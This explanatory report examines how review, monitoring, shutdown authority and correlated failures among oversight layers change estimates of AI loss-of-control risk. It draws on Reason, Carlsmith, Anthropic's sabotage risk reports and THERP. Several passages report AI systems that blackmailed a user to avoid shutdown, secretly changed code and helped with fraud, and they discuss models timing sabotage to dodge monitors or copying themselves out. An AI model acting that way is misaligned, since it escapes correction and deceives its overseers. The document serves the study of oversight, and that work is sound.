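# Whether human organizations lower or raise estimates of AI loss-of-control risk

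## What changes when people and institutions are added to an estimate of loss-of-control risk?

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. Some researchers, AI developers and governments estimate its likelihood by studying only the AI system, including what it can do and how often it misbehaves in tests. Others also consider the people around it, from the engineers who watch it to the executives who can switch it off and the regulators who oversee the company. The two approaches can give very different estimates, and specialists disagree about which is higher. Some expect people to catch most problems, which would lower the estimate. Others point out that colleagues in one company work to the same deadlines and have the same blind spots, so they may all miss the same problem. An analyst who counts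 each of them as a separate safeguard will then underestimate the risk.

### What counts as loss of control

Specialists have not agreed on one definition of loss of control. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) searched the AI literature for a definition that policymakers could use and did not find one. The way defence, aviation and nuclear engineers use the term did not settle the question either.

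The most official definitions of loss of control differ in how severe the loss must be. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which concerns "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review for governments, requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. It adds that experts disagree about how likely this is. A developer that could not halt a coding agent for one afternoon would arguably meet the European definition but would fall well short of the other. Two published estimates may therefore differ simply because one analyst had a temporary loss of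 control in mind and the other a permanent one.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) study AI agents that write code inside the company that built them. They define loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm, so a shutdown order that arrives after the damage counts as a failure.

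People can also lose control without any AI system resisting them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both AI systems that actively undermine the measures meant to contain them and people who passively cede control. It also includes the possibility that people could cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) lists groups of AI systems that interact too fast for anyone to intervene among its accidental cases. People are therefore possible causes of a loss of control as well as safeguards against it.

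### The chain, and the links that a stand-alone estimate leaves out

A risk model is a chain or tree of events, with a probability at each step, that ends in the harm the analyst wants to estimate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modeling into laying out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm and then estimating how likely and severe they are. A short chain is enough to model loss of control.

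1. A misaligned system exists, meaning one whose goals or behaviour depart from what its developers intended.
2. It acts harmfully.
3. Nobody notices.
4. Nobody stops it.
5. The harm becomes irreversible.

Each step has a probability on the condition that all the earlier steps have happened, and the chance of the whole chain is the product:

P = p1 × p2 × p3 × p4 × p5

The conditional probability p3 is the chance that everyone misses this particular system doing this particular harmful thing. It may be much larger than the chance that the same people miss an ordinary software fault.

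A stand-alone estimate is based on the AI system's own properties and leaves out people and institutions, so it covers only the first two links. Anyone who reads the result as the chance of catastrophe is implicitly setting p3, p4 and p5 to 1, as if nobody were watching and no repair were possible. Estimates like this are common. Touzet and colleagues found that public attempts at estimation mostly go no further than measuring what models can do, and they treat such scores as an input to a risk model rather than its output. Carlucci and colleagues also report that most existing frameworks concentrate on misalignment in the model itself.

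Organizations also affect the first two links. They choose the training methods, how many copies of a system to run, and what permissions those copies get. The exposure factor is the amount by which these choices multiply the number of dangerous situations the organization's people must catch. If a company lets ten times as many agents edit its code and changes nothing else, its exposure factor is roughly ten.

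Aviation gives some idea of how much risk can depend on the organization. "Engineering a Safety Culture," a chapter in James Reason's *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), compares the world's airlines. They flew much the same aircraft, and their crews and engineers trained to similar standards. Yet in 1995, a passenger's chance of being in a fatal accident ranged from 1 in 260,000 on the worst carriers to 1 in 11 million on the best, a factor of 42. An engineer who studied only the aircraft would have estimated about the same risk for every airline. Reason attributed most of the gap to safety culture, but he did not separate culture from national and company resources, so the factor of 42 reflects both.

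Carlucci and colleagues considered putting numbers on loss of control and decided against it, because there is no established way to split it into quantifiable steps, there have been no catastrophic cases, and tests of how often models misbehave are still immature. They also object that event trees need a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. If people hand over one decision after another for years, the second link in the chain has no identifiable date. For such cases, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) instead assesses whether people can preserve or restore meaningful agency as they delegate more. These objections are reasons not to treat any product of the five numbers as a measurement, but the chain is still useful because an analyst who writes it down has to say which link a given team is supposed to break.

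### The human layers at an AI developer

A human layer is a person, team or institution that could notice or stop a failure. A problem at an AI developer usually meets them in roughly this order:

| Human layer | What it can do | Links it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who run tests | Find dangerous abilities or bad behaviour before others rely on the system | 1, 2 |
| Monitoring and on-call response | Read suspicious sessions, investigate alerts, shut down a running copy | 3, 4 |
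| Release review | Refuse a release, delay it, or limit who may use the system and for what | 2, 4 |
| Executives with power to pause | Halt training or use across the company | 4 |
| The board | Question the executives and overrule them | 4 |
| Outside evaluators | Test the system, or check the company's own tests, from outside its chain of command | 1, 3 |
| Regulators | Demand reports, investigate, order changes | 3, 4, 5 |

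Problems don't always pass through each level of oversight in order. An outside evaluator may see a system before its release, and an employee may take a concern straight to the top of the organization. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed a generic developer from public documents and found six human roles inside it: the engineer who reviews code changes, the person who approves an agent's unusual commands, a small audit team that reads a minority of flagged cases, an incident-response function, an executive-level safety officer, and any employee who can report concerning behaviour. Governance bodies such as OpenAI's Board Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust sit above these roles. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act adds state oversight by requiring developers to report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if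 the threat is imminent.

Outside analysts can't easily judge how much credit to give some of these layers. Carlucci and colleagues reviewed the published frameworks and found no named person with the authority to pause or restrict a model. They did find a named officer who may widen internal use before a full audit, but none whose job is to narrow it. The researchers acknowledge that the companies may well have such people and not disclose them. An outside analyst who gives credit for "executives can pause" is still relying on a role that nobody outside the company can currently match to a person.

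A list of layers also doesn't show how they affect one another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists AI systems, humans, institutions, infrastructure and incentives as the components of a full assessment, but warns that the list is not a causal model and that the assessor must supply the connections. For instance, the human code reviewer at the generic developer works from an AI reviewer's output, so if the AI reviewer misses a flaw, the human starts from a report that doesn't mention it.

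### Reason's Swiss cheese model

Reason's Swiss cheese model is the best-known picture of how layers connect. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) explains that hazardous technologies have many defences: engineered ones such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, people such as pilots and control-room operators, and procedures. Each defence is like a slice of cheese with holes in it, except that these holes keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, but an accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through.

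Reason attributes the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and rule violations of people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually short-lived. Latent conditions are weaknesses that earlier design or management decisions introduced and that go unnoticed until something triggers them. They make errors more likely, for example through time pressure, understaffing or fatigue, and they leave lasting holes in the defences, such as alarms that nobody trusts or procedures that nobody can follow. Reason calls latent conditions "resident pathogens" and considers them a better target for prevention, because people can find and remove them before an accident, while an operator's next slip is hard to foresee.

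Some of the support for this emphasis comes from nuclear power. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) draws on an industry analysis that identified 387 root causes of 180 significant events in 1983 and 1984. Operators initiated only about 8 percent of those causes, and most came from maintenance or managers' decisions. Sorting causes into categories involves judgement, and the analysis covers reported events, not disasters, but the imbalance is large.

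The 1990 paper also describes how one bad decision by senior managers about money, staff or time causes a different fault in each department. Operations has too few people and poor schedules, training produces inadequate skills, maintenance does shoddy work, and procurement buys defective equipment. An inspector who visited each department would see four separate problems. At an AI developer, a decision to release a model a month early could similarly leave the testers with fewer days, the on-call team with monitoring rules written for the previous model, and the release reviewers with an unfinished report.

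Layers are independent if the failure of one doesn't change the probability that another will fail. A common cause is a single condition that makes several layers fail at once, as the early release date might.

Both camps can draw on Reason's model. Those who expect organizations to lower the risk can cite his 1990 paper, which calls the probability that an isolated action will get through all the defences of a highly protected system "vanishingly small". Those who expect the layers to fail together can cite *Achieving a safe culture* (Reason, 1998): "Only culture can affect all the 'cheese slices'". The two passages are compatible because the first concerns a single unsafe act that meets sound defences, while the second concerns an influence that has already weakened every defence before the act takes place.

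Many later readers kept only the reassuring half of Reason's model. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (2005) describes holes that open and close at random and line up by chance. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticises the model as an older idea "in which failure is assumed to be random". The criticism fits the popular diagram better than Reason's own account, since he wrote in 2000 that mishaps, far from being random, tend to fall into recurrent patterns. The idea that the holes line up by chance has nonetheless passed into AI policy. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence" and names the Swiss cheese model, with vaccines, masks and hand-washing as its example. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, also start from Reason's model, but they ask whether the safety techniques in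 use would fail together.

Reason argued that management in particular was likely to cause trouble. Managers face production pressure, the push from deadlines, money or rivals to keep work moving when safety would call for a delay. In the short run, he argued, production tends to take priority because spending on it has fairly certain results and quick, clear feedback. Spending on safety has uncertain results, and the feedback is mostly negative, intermittent and often deceptive until something goes badly wrong. Long quiet periods make this worse. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's term normalization of deviance describes how people come to accept a departure from safe practice because nothing bad has followed. Reason describes something similar in organizations that know about a gap in their defences and work around it instead of fixing it.

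In the 1998 paper he argues that layered defences greatly reduce the likelihood of a bad accident, but also hide the system's condition from the people who run it. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) likewise treat organizations as both a source of AI risk and a protection against it. They list organizational failure as a source of catastrophe separate from rogue AI, and their remedies include better organizational cultures, audits and multiple layers of defence.

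### Lower or higher than which number?

Whether organizations lower or raise an estimate depends on which estimate is the baseline. Some comparisons start from the stand-alone estimate, and others from an estimate that already includes the human layers and credits each one as independent.

To illustrate the difference with invented figures, suppose that, for a given amount of use, there is a 1 in 100 chance that a system is misaligned and does something that will cause irreversible harm unless a person intervenes. Three human layers could prevent the harm, and each on its own misses 1 such problem in 10. If the layers were independent, all three would miss 1 problem in 1,000, but suppose they share some weakness and together miss 1 in 20.

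| What the analyst assumes | Problems that get past everyone | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| No people in the model (stand-alone) | all | 1 in 100 |
| Three independent layers | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Three layers with a shared weakness | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Shared weakness and an exposure factor of 30 | 1 in 20 | about 1 in 67 |

If the third row is correct, the organization makes the risk 20 times smaller than the stand-alone estimate, but the risk is still 50 times larger than the estimate with independent layers. Two analysts can therefore agree on all the facts, yet one can report that people lower the risk and the other that people raise it, because they start from different estimates. Whether 1 in 20 is roughly right depends on how far real layers depart from independence, which is a matter of arithmetic and evidence.

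In the last row, the organization raises the risk above both baselines. Its layers still catch 19 problems in 20, but the company runs many more agents and gives them much more access, so 30 times as many dangerous situations reach those layers. This comparison holds only if the stand-alone figure of 1 in 100 assumed the smaller amount of use. If that figure already included the company's expansion plans, the last row counts them twice.

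The claim that organizations raise the risk therefore has a modest version and a strong one. The modest version is that the layers reduce risk less than they would if they failed independently, and evidence that they tend to miss the same problems is enough to support it. The strong version is that a company is more dangerous than its AI system looks in isolation. Supporting that also requires evidence of how many dangerous situations the company's own choices have added.

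## What is the case that review, monitoring and shutdown authority lower the estimate?

People who expect organizations to lower the estimate point to the last three links of the chain. A misaligned system that does something harmful still has to escape notice, avoid shutdown and cause irreparable damage, and people may be able to stop it at each point.

The argument also depends on small failures coming before large ones. Weak systems are clumsy, and companies usually try new systems on minor work first, so a tendency to misbehave will probably show up in a small failure before it can cause a large one. The company can then fix the system, restrict it, postpone its release or switch it off. If organizations do this reliably, the third and fourth links become much less likely to hold. The first link also becomes less likely to hold, because developers learn something from each correction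 about how to train the next system.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, while people and organizations stay in control of it. In one of their examples, an owner tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took the order too literally might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned. Nobody would put such a robot in charge of anything important. They call this filtering "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology".

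They doubt that requiring a person to approve every action is effective. They argue that in most settings the person ends up approving actions without scrutiny, or a less careful competitor wins the business. They prefer audits before deployment, monitors that call in a person when behaviour departs from what the operator expects, and circuit breakers that halt a system at a preset threshold. They would also limit each system's permissions to what its task requires and make its actions reversible where possible. They count financial controls and safety regulation outside the developer as further layers of protection.

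As evidence that institutions learn, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden stock-market fall in which automated trading probably played a part and which led to new curbs on trading. They also compare self-driving car companies. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and leads on safety, while Cruise moved faster, had worse safety outcomes and lost its licence. Uber eventually sold its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped to cause these commercial results. So few companies can't establish that, and the two also give a counterexample. Social media companies arguably neglected safety for years because it was hard to trace a harm to a product, and regulators were slow to act. If an AI agent deleted a customer's database, the harm could be traced to the product, much as it can after a car crash. A gradual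 handover of decisions to AI systems would be closer to the social media case.

The filtering argument is weaker inside an AI developer. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the risk comes from deployment, and they assume that a system will have worked reliably in low-stakes settings before anyone trusts it in high-stakes ones. But a developer may use a new model on its own code and safety research before any customer or regulator has seen it. One of the model's first uses would then be one of its most consequential, and only the company's own staff could catch a failure.

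Narayanan and Kapoor later published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which answers common misreadings and compares their view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI capabilities rise very quickly. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. By the same reasoning, a run of small, correctable failures in weak systems is some evidence that organizations can cope with them, but it doesn't show that failures will stay small as the systems improve.

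Narayanan and Kapoor predict that institutions will mostly do their job. Hendrycks and colleagues make a more conditional case, describing the better cultures, audits and layered defences that institutions would need. They cite Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the Challenger disaster as examples of organizational failure, and they warn that an AI company might suppress its employees' concerns. An analyst can't lower the estimate because of the protections they describe until a company has built them, although high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous operations with few accidents, suggest that this is possible.

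### How much credit a developer gives its own safeguards

Several of Anthropic's risk reports explicitly count monitoring and response. In its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) assessed whether its model Claude Opus 4 might act autonomously, against the company's intentions, in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic calls this sabotage risk and treats it as somewhat broader than loss of control. It examined nine pathways, such as the model copying itself out of the company or planting weaknesses in code to help its successors. For each pathway, it asked how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, its apparent goals, the company's ability to detect and respond to dangerous behaviour, and anything specific to that pathway. It concluded that the risk was very low but "not completely negligible".

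Anthropic described its monitoring as "incomplete but nontrivial" and wrote that a substantial weakening of any of its main sources of reassurance could raise the risk substantially. Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman said in a talk about the exercise, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), that without monitoring, current models can already "do a lot of quite scary things". If he is right, a stand-alone estimate for these models would be higher than the one Anthropic published.

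However, detection worked partly because the model was weak. In one test, researchers gave Opus 4 an ordinary task and a harmful side task that it had to complete without getting caught. When the model reasoned in writing before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the side task, which made it easy to catch. Another test measured whether it could time its sabotage to avoid occasional checks. It did extremely badly in the conditions that most resembled real use, but it was somewhat competent when monitored work differed obviously from unmonitored work. Opus 4 was also unreliable on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of autonomous work, so Anthropic expected it to fail visibly often enough for staff to notice and add safeguards. The company was not sure that its tests had drawn out the model's full ability, and it warned that near-future models might be able to subvert many of the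 same tests and safeguards. The probability that staff miss a problem therefore depends on the model they are monitoring, and an estimate based on Opus 4 doesn't carry over to a more capable model.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives human intervention a term of its own. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a summary of the report, describes how the company splits the expected harm from each type of misalignment into three factors:

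expected harm = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody mitigates

The human layers and their automated tools enter the estimate through the third factor. Anthropic judges that it would be likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from misalignment that it already knows about or that appears only in particular situations. It calls mitigation only "somewhat likely" for misalignment that is both unknown and present across a wide range of situations. The company attaches no numbers to these words. If "likely" means 80 percent, "somewhat likely" means 60 percent, and successful mitigation prevents all the harm, the safeguards leave a fifth of the expected harm in the first case and two fifths in the second.

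Anthropic's case for "likely" is that a misaligned model would make many harmful attempts, many of them where monitors could see them, and that staff would detect at least one and then act. If each attempt had, for illustration, a 5 percent chance of detection, a model that tried once would escape detection 95 percent of the time, but a model that tried 50 times would escape every time in only about 8 percent of cases (0.95^50 ≈ 0.08). Even patchy monitoring can therefore work well against a model that tries repeatedly. It offers much less protection against a single decisive act, and Anthropic had conceded in 2025 that its evidence was weaker for one-off actions. The calculation also depends on the chance of detection being the same each time, which would not be true of a model that could tell when nobody was watching.

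Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, disputes several of these judgements. He doubts that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out. He also rejects the "somewhat likely" rating for unknown, widespread misalignment, because the company is unlikely to have mitigated something it never detected. This second objection is persuasive for safeguards that depend on recognising the problem, but less so for limits on permissions, which can restrict a model's actions even when nobody suspects misalignment.

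In a February 2026 report, Anthropic called the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible." METR (2026), an outside organization that evaluates AI systems, agreed with the rating but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This reasoning applies the argument from early failures, since weeks of wide use gave many people a chance to run into trouble.

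METR was harsher about a different part of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), which rated the risk from AI systems that automate research and development as very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that Anthropic had not adequately supported that conclusion. Outside evaluators can evidently dissent, although publishing a disagreement does not give them the power to stop a release.

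### Carlsmith's estimate with different human responses

Developers give their ratings in words, so readers can't tell from them how much a different human response would change the total. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave a numerical estimate of the chance that misaligned, power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power. Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

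| Step | Probability | Where people's responses enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 0.65 | Hardly at all |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | Hardly at all |
| 3. It is much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | Testing exposes problems; regulation and liability discourage risky deployment |
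| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, causing damage of, say, more than $1 trillion | 0.65 | People respond to earlier warnings |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 0.40 | People contain and correct the systems |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | Not at all |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 percent. The note gives only the new total, so it doesn't show whether he had lost confidence in institutions or changed his mind about the technology.

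Correction sits mainly in step 5, since that is where people either stop the damage from spreading or fail to. If every other number stays the same, the total moves in proportion to that step:

| Probability of step 5 | Total risk by 2070 |
|---|---|
| 1.00 (nobody corrects anything, and nothing else limits the systems) | about 12.8% |
| 0.80 | about 10% |
| 0.40 (Carlsmith's figure) | about 5% |
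| 0.10 | about 1.3% |

Carlsmith's figure for step 5 makes the total 2.5 times smaller than it would be if harmful power-seeking on that scale always led to disempowerment. Human correction accounts for only part of that reduction, because a misaligned system might also lack the ability to take over. A reader can accept everything Carlsmith believes about AI technology and still get to 1.3 percent by trusting institutions more than he does, or to 10 percent by trusting them less.

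Step 5 applies only in a world where testing, regulation and earlier warnings have already failed to prevent a trillion dollars of damage. An analyst who puts 0.10 there, as in the bottom row, has to believe that the same society then recovers nine times in ten. A disaster on that scale might well provoke a much stronger response than the warnings did. Carlsmith suggests that frightening failures could bring product recalls, new laws, international agreements or even large-scale bans on certain automated systems, and he notes that nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. Even so, evidence that institutions usually catch problems early is relevant to steps 3 and 4 and much less relevant to step 5.

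An optimist about institutions should therefore lower the probabilities of all three steps. With invented values of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.10 for steps 3 to 5, the total falls to about 0.7 percent. A pessimist who used 0.50, 0.80 and 0.80 would get about 16 percent. Their totals would differ by a factor of more than 20, even though they agreed completely about whether such systems are feasible and whether companies want to build them.

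Carlsmith warned against taking any of his numbers too seriously. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. He also worried that people estimating a long chain of steps find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have happened, and so treat the steps as less connected than they are. For human correction, that mistake would make the total too low, because at step 5 an analyst would picture today's institutions instead of ones that have already failed twice.

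### Would people see the signs in time?

The argument for lowering the estimate depends on people seeing early failures, and a capable system may not produce any that they can see. Carlsmith calls early misbehaviour a "warning shot" and expects these warnings to become rarer as systems improve, whether or not the systems are any safer. This is because a more capable system can better predict which attempts people would catch. Correction can also make warnings rarer, since a model penalised whenever it is caught lying may learn to avoid only the lies that the developer would detect.

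Current AI systems have already shown many failures. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues reported in 2026 on simulations in which AI agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. In earlier experiments, models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. These situations were artificial, but researchers saw the failures before any catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem in which defenders have real advantages, including the ability to examine a system's internal workings and to use other AI systems to detect deception.

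This reply is good evidence about the systems that people have caught, but it can't settle what a better deceiver would do, since nobody can count the failures that went unseen. A clean record should be less reassuring when a system is better able to hide its misalignment. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is severely misaligned, and that a well-aligned model always passes its tests. If the tests would detect a misaligned model 95 percent of the time, a clean record lowers the estimate from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent. If they would detect it only 10 percent of the time, a clean record lowers the estimate to about 9 percent.

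*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* identifies this as the central assumption in Anthropic's August report. The company argues that its models are unlikely to be good at secretly undermining oversight, then treats the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence that serious misalignment is rare. If the assumption is wrong, several of the report's other conclusions lose support. Testing has also become less informative. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it was less confident than before in part of its assessment of Model 2, an internal model, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

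Staff can also overlook failures in plain view. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs, and that the company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. He adds that developers already detect and tolerate a good deal of minor misbehaviour, so they would recognise a serious attempt only if it looked different from what they are used to seeing. A model would not need to hide an attempt that resembled the misbehaviour they already expect.

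### Authority and time to act

Even an obvious warning helps only if someone can act on it. There is some evidence that companies hold models back. In August 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 to the public, and that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Both companies potentially gave something up by doing this. But the Anthropic case is hard to read as a shutdown. Staff could still use Model 2 internally, where several of the sabotage pathways Anthropic has identified begin, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic may have built the model for internal work in the first place. Withholding a model from the public does much more to prevent misuse than to protect the developer from the model itself.

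An incident from the Cuban Missile Crisis shows how much can depend on one person's authority. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that in 1962, US warships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine that had lost radio contact and carried a nuclear torpedo. The captain and the political officer both gave the consent required for a launch, but Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's commander, happened to be on board and persuaded the captain to wait for orders from Moscow. On any other submarine in the area, those two consents would have been enough. Supporters of human oversight can fairly cite Arkhipov as proof that it works. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the outcome to luck, since no one had put him on that submarine as a safeguard. As long as outsiders can't identify who at an AI developer has the authority to pause a model, they have the same reason to doubt that a good outcome there would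 be due to more than luck.

A company's authority also covers only its own systems. Carlsmith expects that even after most responsible developers know their most capable agents are unsafe in some circumstances, others will use such agents anyway for profit or advantage, which will pressure the cautious developers to follow. He compares the problem to climate change, where emissions kept rising for decades after scientists reached a consensus in the 1980s.

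Time may be the scarcest of the three. Anthropic's 2025 pilot took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people, according to Bowman. When the company finalised it in late October, its conclusions did not cover two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was confident in Opus 4 partly because it resembled the model before it. Slow review is tolerable while that pattern holds, but it becomes a serious weakness if capabilities jump between reviews. Switching off one running copy takes much less time than a review, so the speed of review matters most for problems that nobody recognises as emergencies.

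### Where the stated estimates stand

Anthropic's risk rating has risen since 2025. In an April 2026 update for its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and listed internal monitoring and security controls among its mitigations. By August it had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

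| Estimate | Stated risk | How it counts institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 and 2022 | About 5% by 2070, later above 10% | Within steps 3, 4 and 5 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | No number | As the main reason for optimism |
| Anthropic, 2025, on Opus 4 | Very low, not completely negligible | Detection and response as one source of reassurance |
| Anthropic, February 2026, on Opus 4.6 | Very low, not negligible | Monitoring and response among the safeguards |
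| Anthropic, April 2026, on Mythos Preview | Very low, higher than before | Monitoring and security among the mitigations |
| Anthropic, August 2026, on Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low | A separate factor for unmitigated harm |

These ratings differ in scope. Carlsmith's covers all developers worldwide until 2070, while Anthropic's cover one company's current models. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give a probability and call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero.

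All of these estimates already account for institutions, so an analyst who lowers one of them further for human oversight would be counting that oversight twice. None comes with a matching figure that leaves institutions out. Carlsmith's step 5 is the closest, and it reduces the total by a factor of 2.5 at most. Optimists who want a hundredfold or thousandfold reduction have to multiply the effects of several layers of oversight, which is valid only if the layers fail independently.

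## What happens to the arithmetic when layers fail together?

If ten safety techniques each fail one time in ten, and they fail independently, all ten will fail at once only one time in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, so that each one fails exactly when the others do, all ten will fail one time in ten, and nine of them add no protection. Dung and Mai give both calculations in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. The two answers differ by a factor of a billion, although each technique is equally reliable in both cases. An analyst therefore can't infer much about how often all the layers fail from how often each one does.

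### Seven techniques with overlapping weaknesses

Dung and Mai looked for overlap among seven ways of training or designing an AI system to be safe. For each technique, they asked whether it could fail under seven conditions:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay for safety, for example by accepting a less capable product.
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- A system starts to feign good behaviour early in its training.
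- Several AI systems collude.
- Retraining on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging a piece of work is no easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

The three cheapest techniques train a model on ratings from people, ratings from another AI system, or answers from a weaker supervisor. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. The techniques with the fewest weaknesses are expensive. They are Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals, and iterated amplification, in which a person breaks each hard task into pieces that weaker AI systems can handle. Dung and Mai doubt that private companies will pay for either, because companies that do risk falling behind. If they are right, production pressure tends to remove the techniques that would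 fail on different occasions from the rest.

An option that needs fewer resources might be to combine debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, with methods that read and alter a model's internal representations. According to the paper, the only weakness the two approaches clearly share is that good behaviour in training may not carry over outside it.

These are theoretical judgements, and some are shaky. For example, the paper's table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but its text says the technique may be prone to both. Two techniques that share a weakness may also rarely fail together if the condition that defeats them is rare. Dung and Mai leave out governance, monitoring and safety evaluations, though they consider them promising additions because they work so differently from training techniques. Their comparison therefore supports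 caution about combining similar training methods, but an analyst can't use it to decide how much to lower a risk estimate because of a reviewer or a board.

### Multiplying conditional probabilities

For three layers A, B and C, the chance that a problem gets past all of them is

P(all miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed) × P(C misses, given that A and B missed)

This formula is always true. Multiplying the three layers' ordinary miss rates gives the same answer only if the layers are independent.

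*Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) gives an example in which a maintenance technician sets up test equipment and uses it to calibrate three instrument settings. There is a 1 in 100 chance of setting up the equipment wrongly. If that happens, the first setting will seem to be off, and the technician will "correct" it. When the second also seems to be off, nine technicians in ten will become suspicious and check the equipment. The tenth will carry on and get the second and third settings wrong too. The chance of getting all three wrong is 0.01 × 1 × 0.1 × 1, or 1 in 1,000. If the three mistakes were independent, each with a 1 in 100 chance, the probability would be 1 in a million, so an analyst who assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of a thousand.

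Analysts rarely have data on how often one person misses what another has already missed. Without such data, they can use the handbook's Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which sorts the dependence between two successive tasks into five levels. Each level has a formula for the chance that the later task fails if the earlier one has failed. Yang and Park (2026) set out the formulas in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. In the table below, k is a layer's ordinary miss rate, and three human layers each have k = 0.1.

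| Dependence on the previous layer | Chance of a miss once the previous layer has missed | With k = 0.1 | All three miss | Equivalent number of independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.1 | 0.001 | 3 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.145 | 0.0021 | 2.7 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.229 | 0.0052 | 2.3 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.55 | 0.030 | 1.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

For moderate dependence, the calculation is 0.1 × 0.229 × 0.229. The last column gives the number of independent layers, each with a miss rate of 1 in 10, that would give the same protection. Under high dependence, a company with three layers gets the protection of about one and a half independent layers.

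Swain and Guttmann advise choosing a higher level of dependence when tasks are close together in time or space, and when the people involved have similar status, training and responsibilities. They tell analysts to take the higher level when they can't decide between two, and to be suspicious of any very low joint probability. They consider complete independence between a worker and a checker "most unusual".

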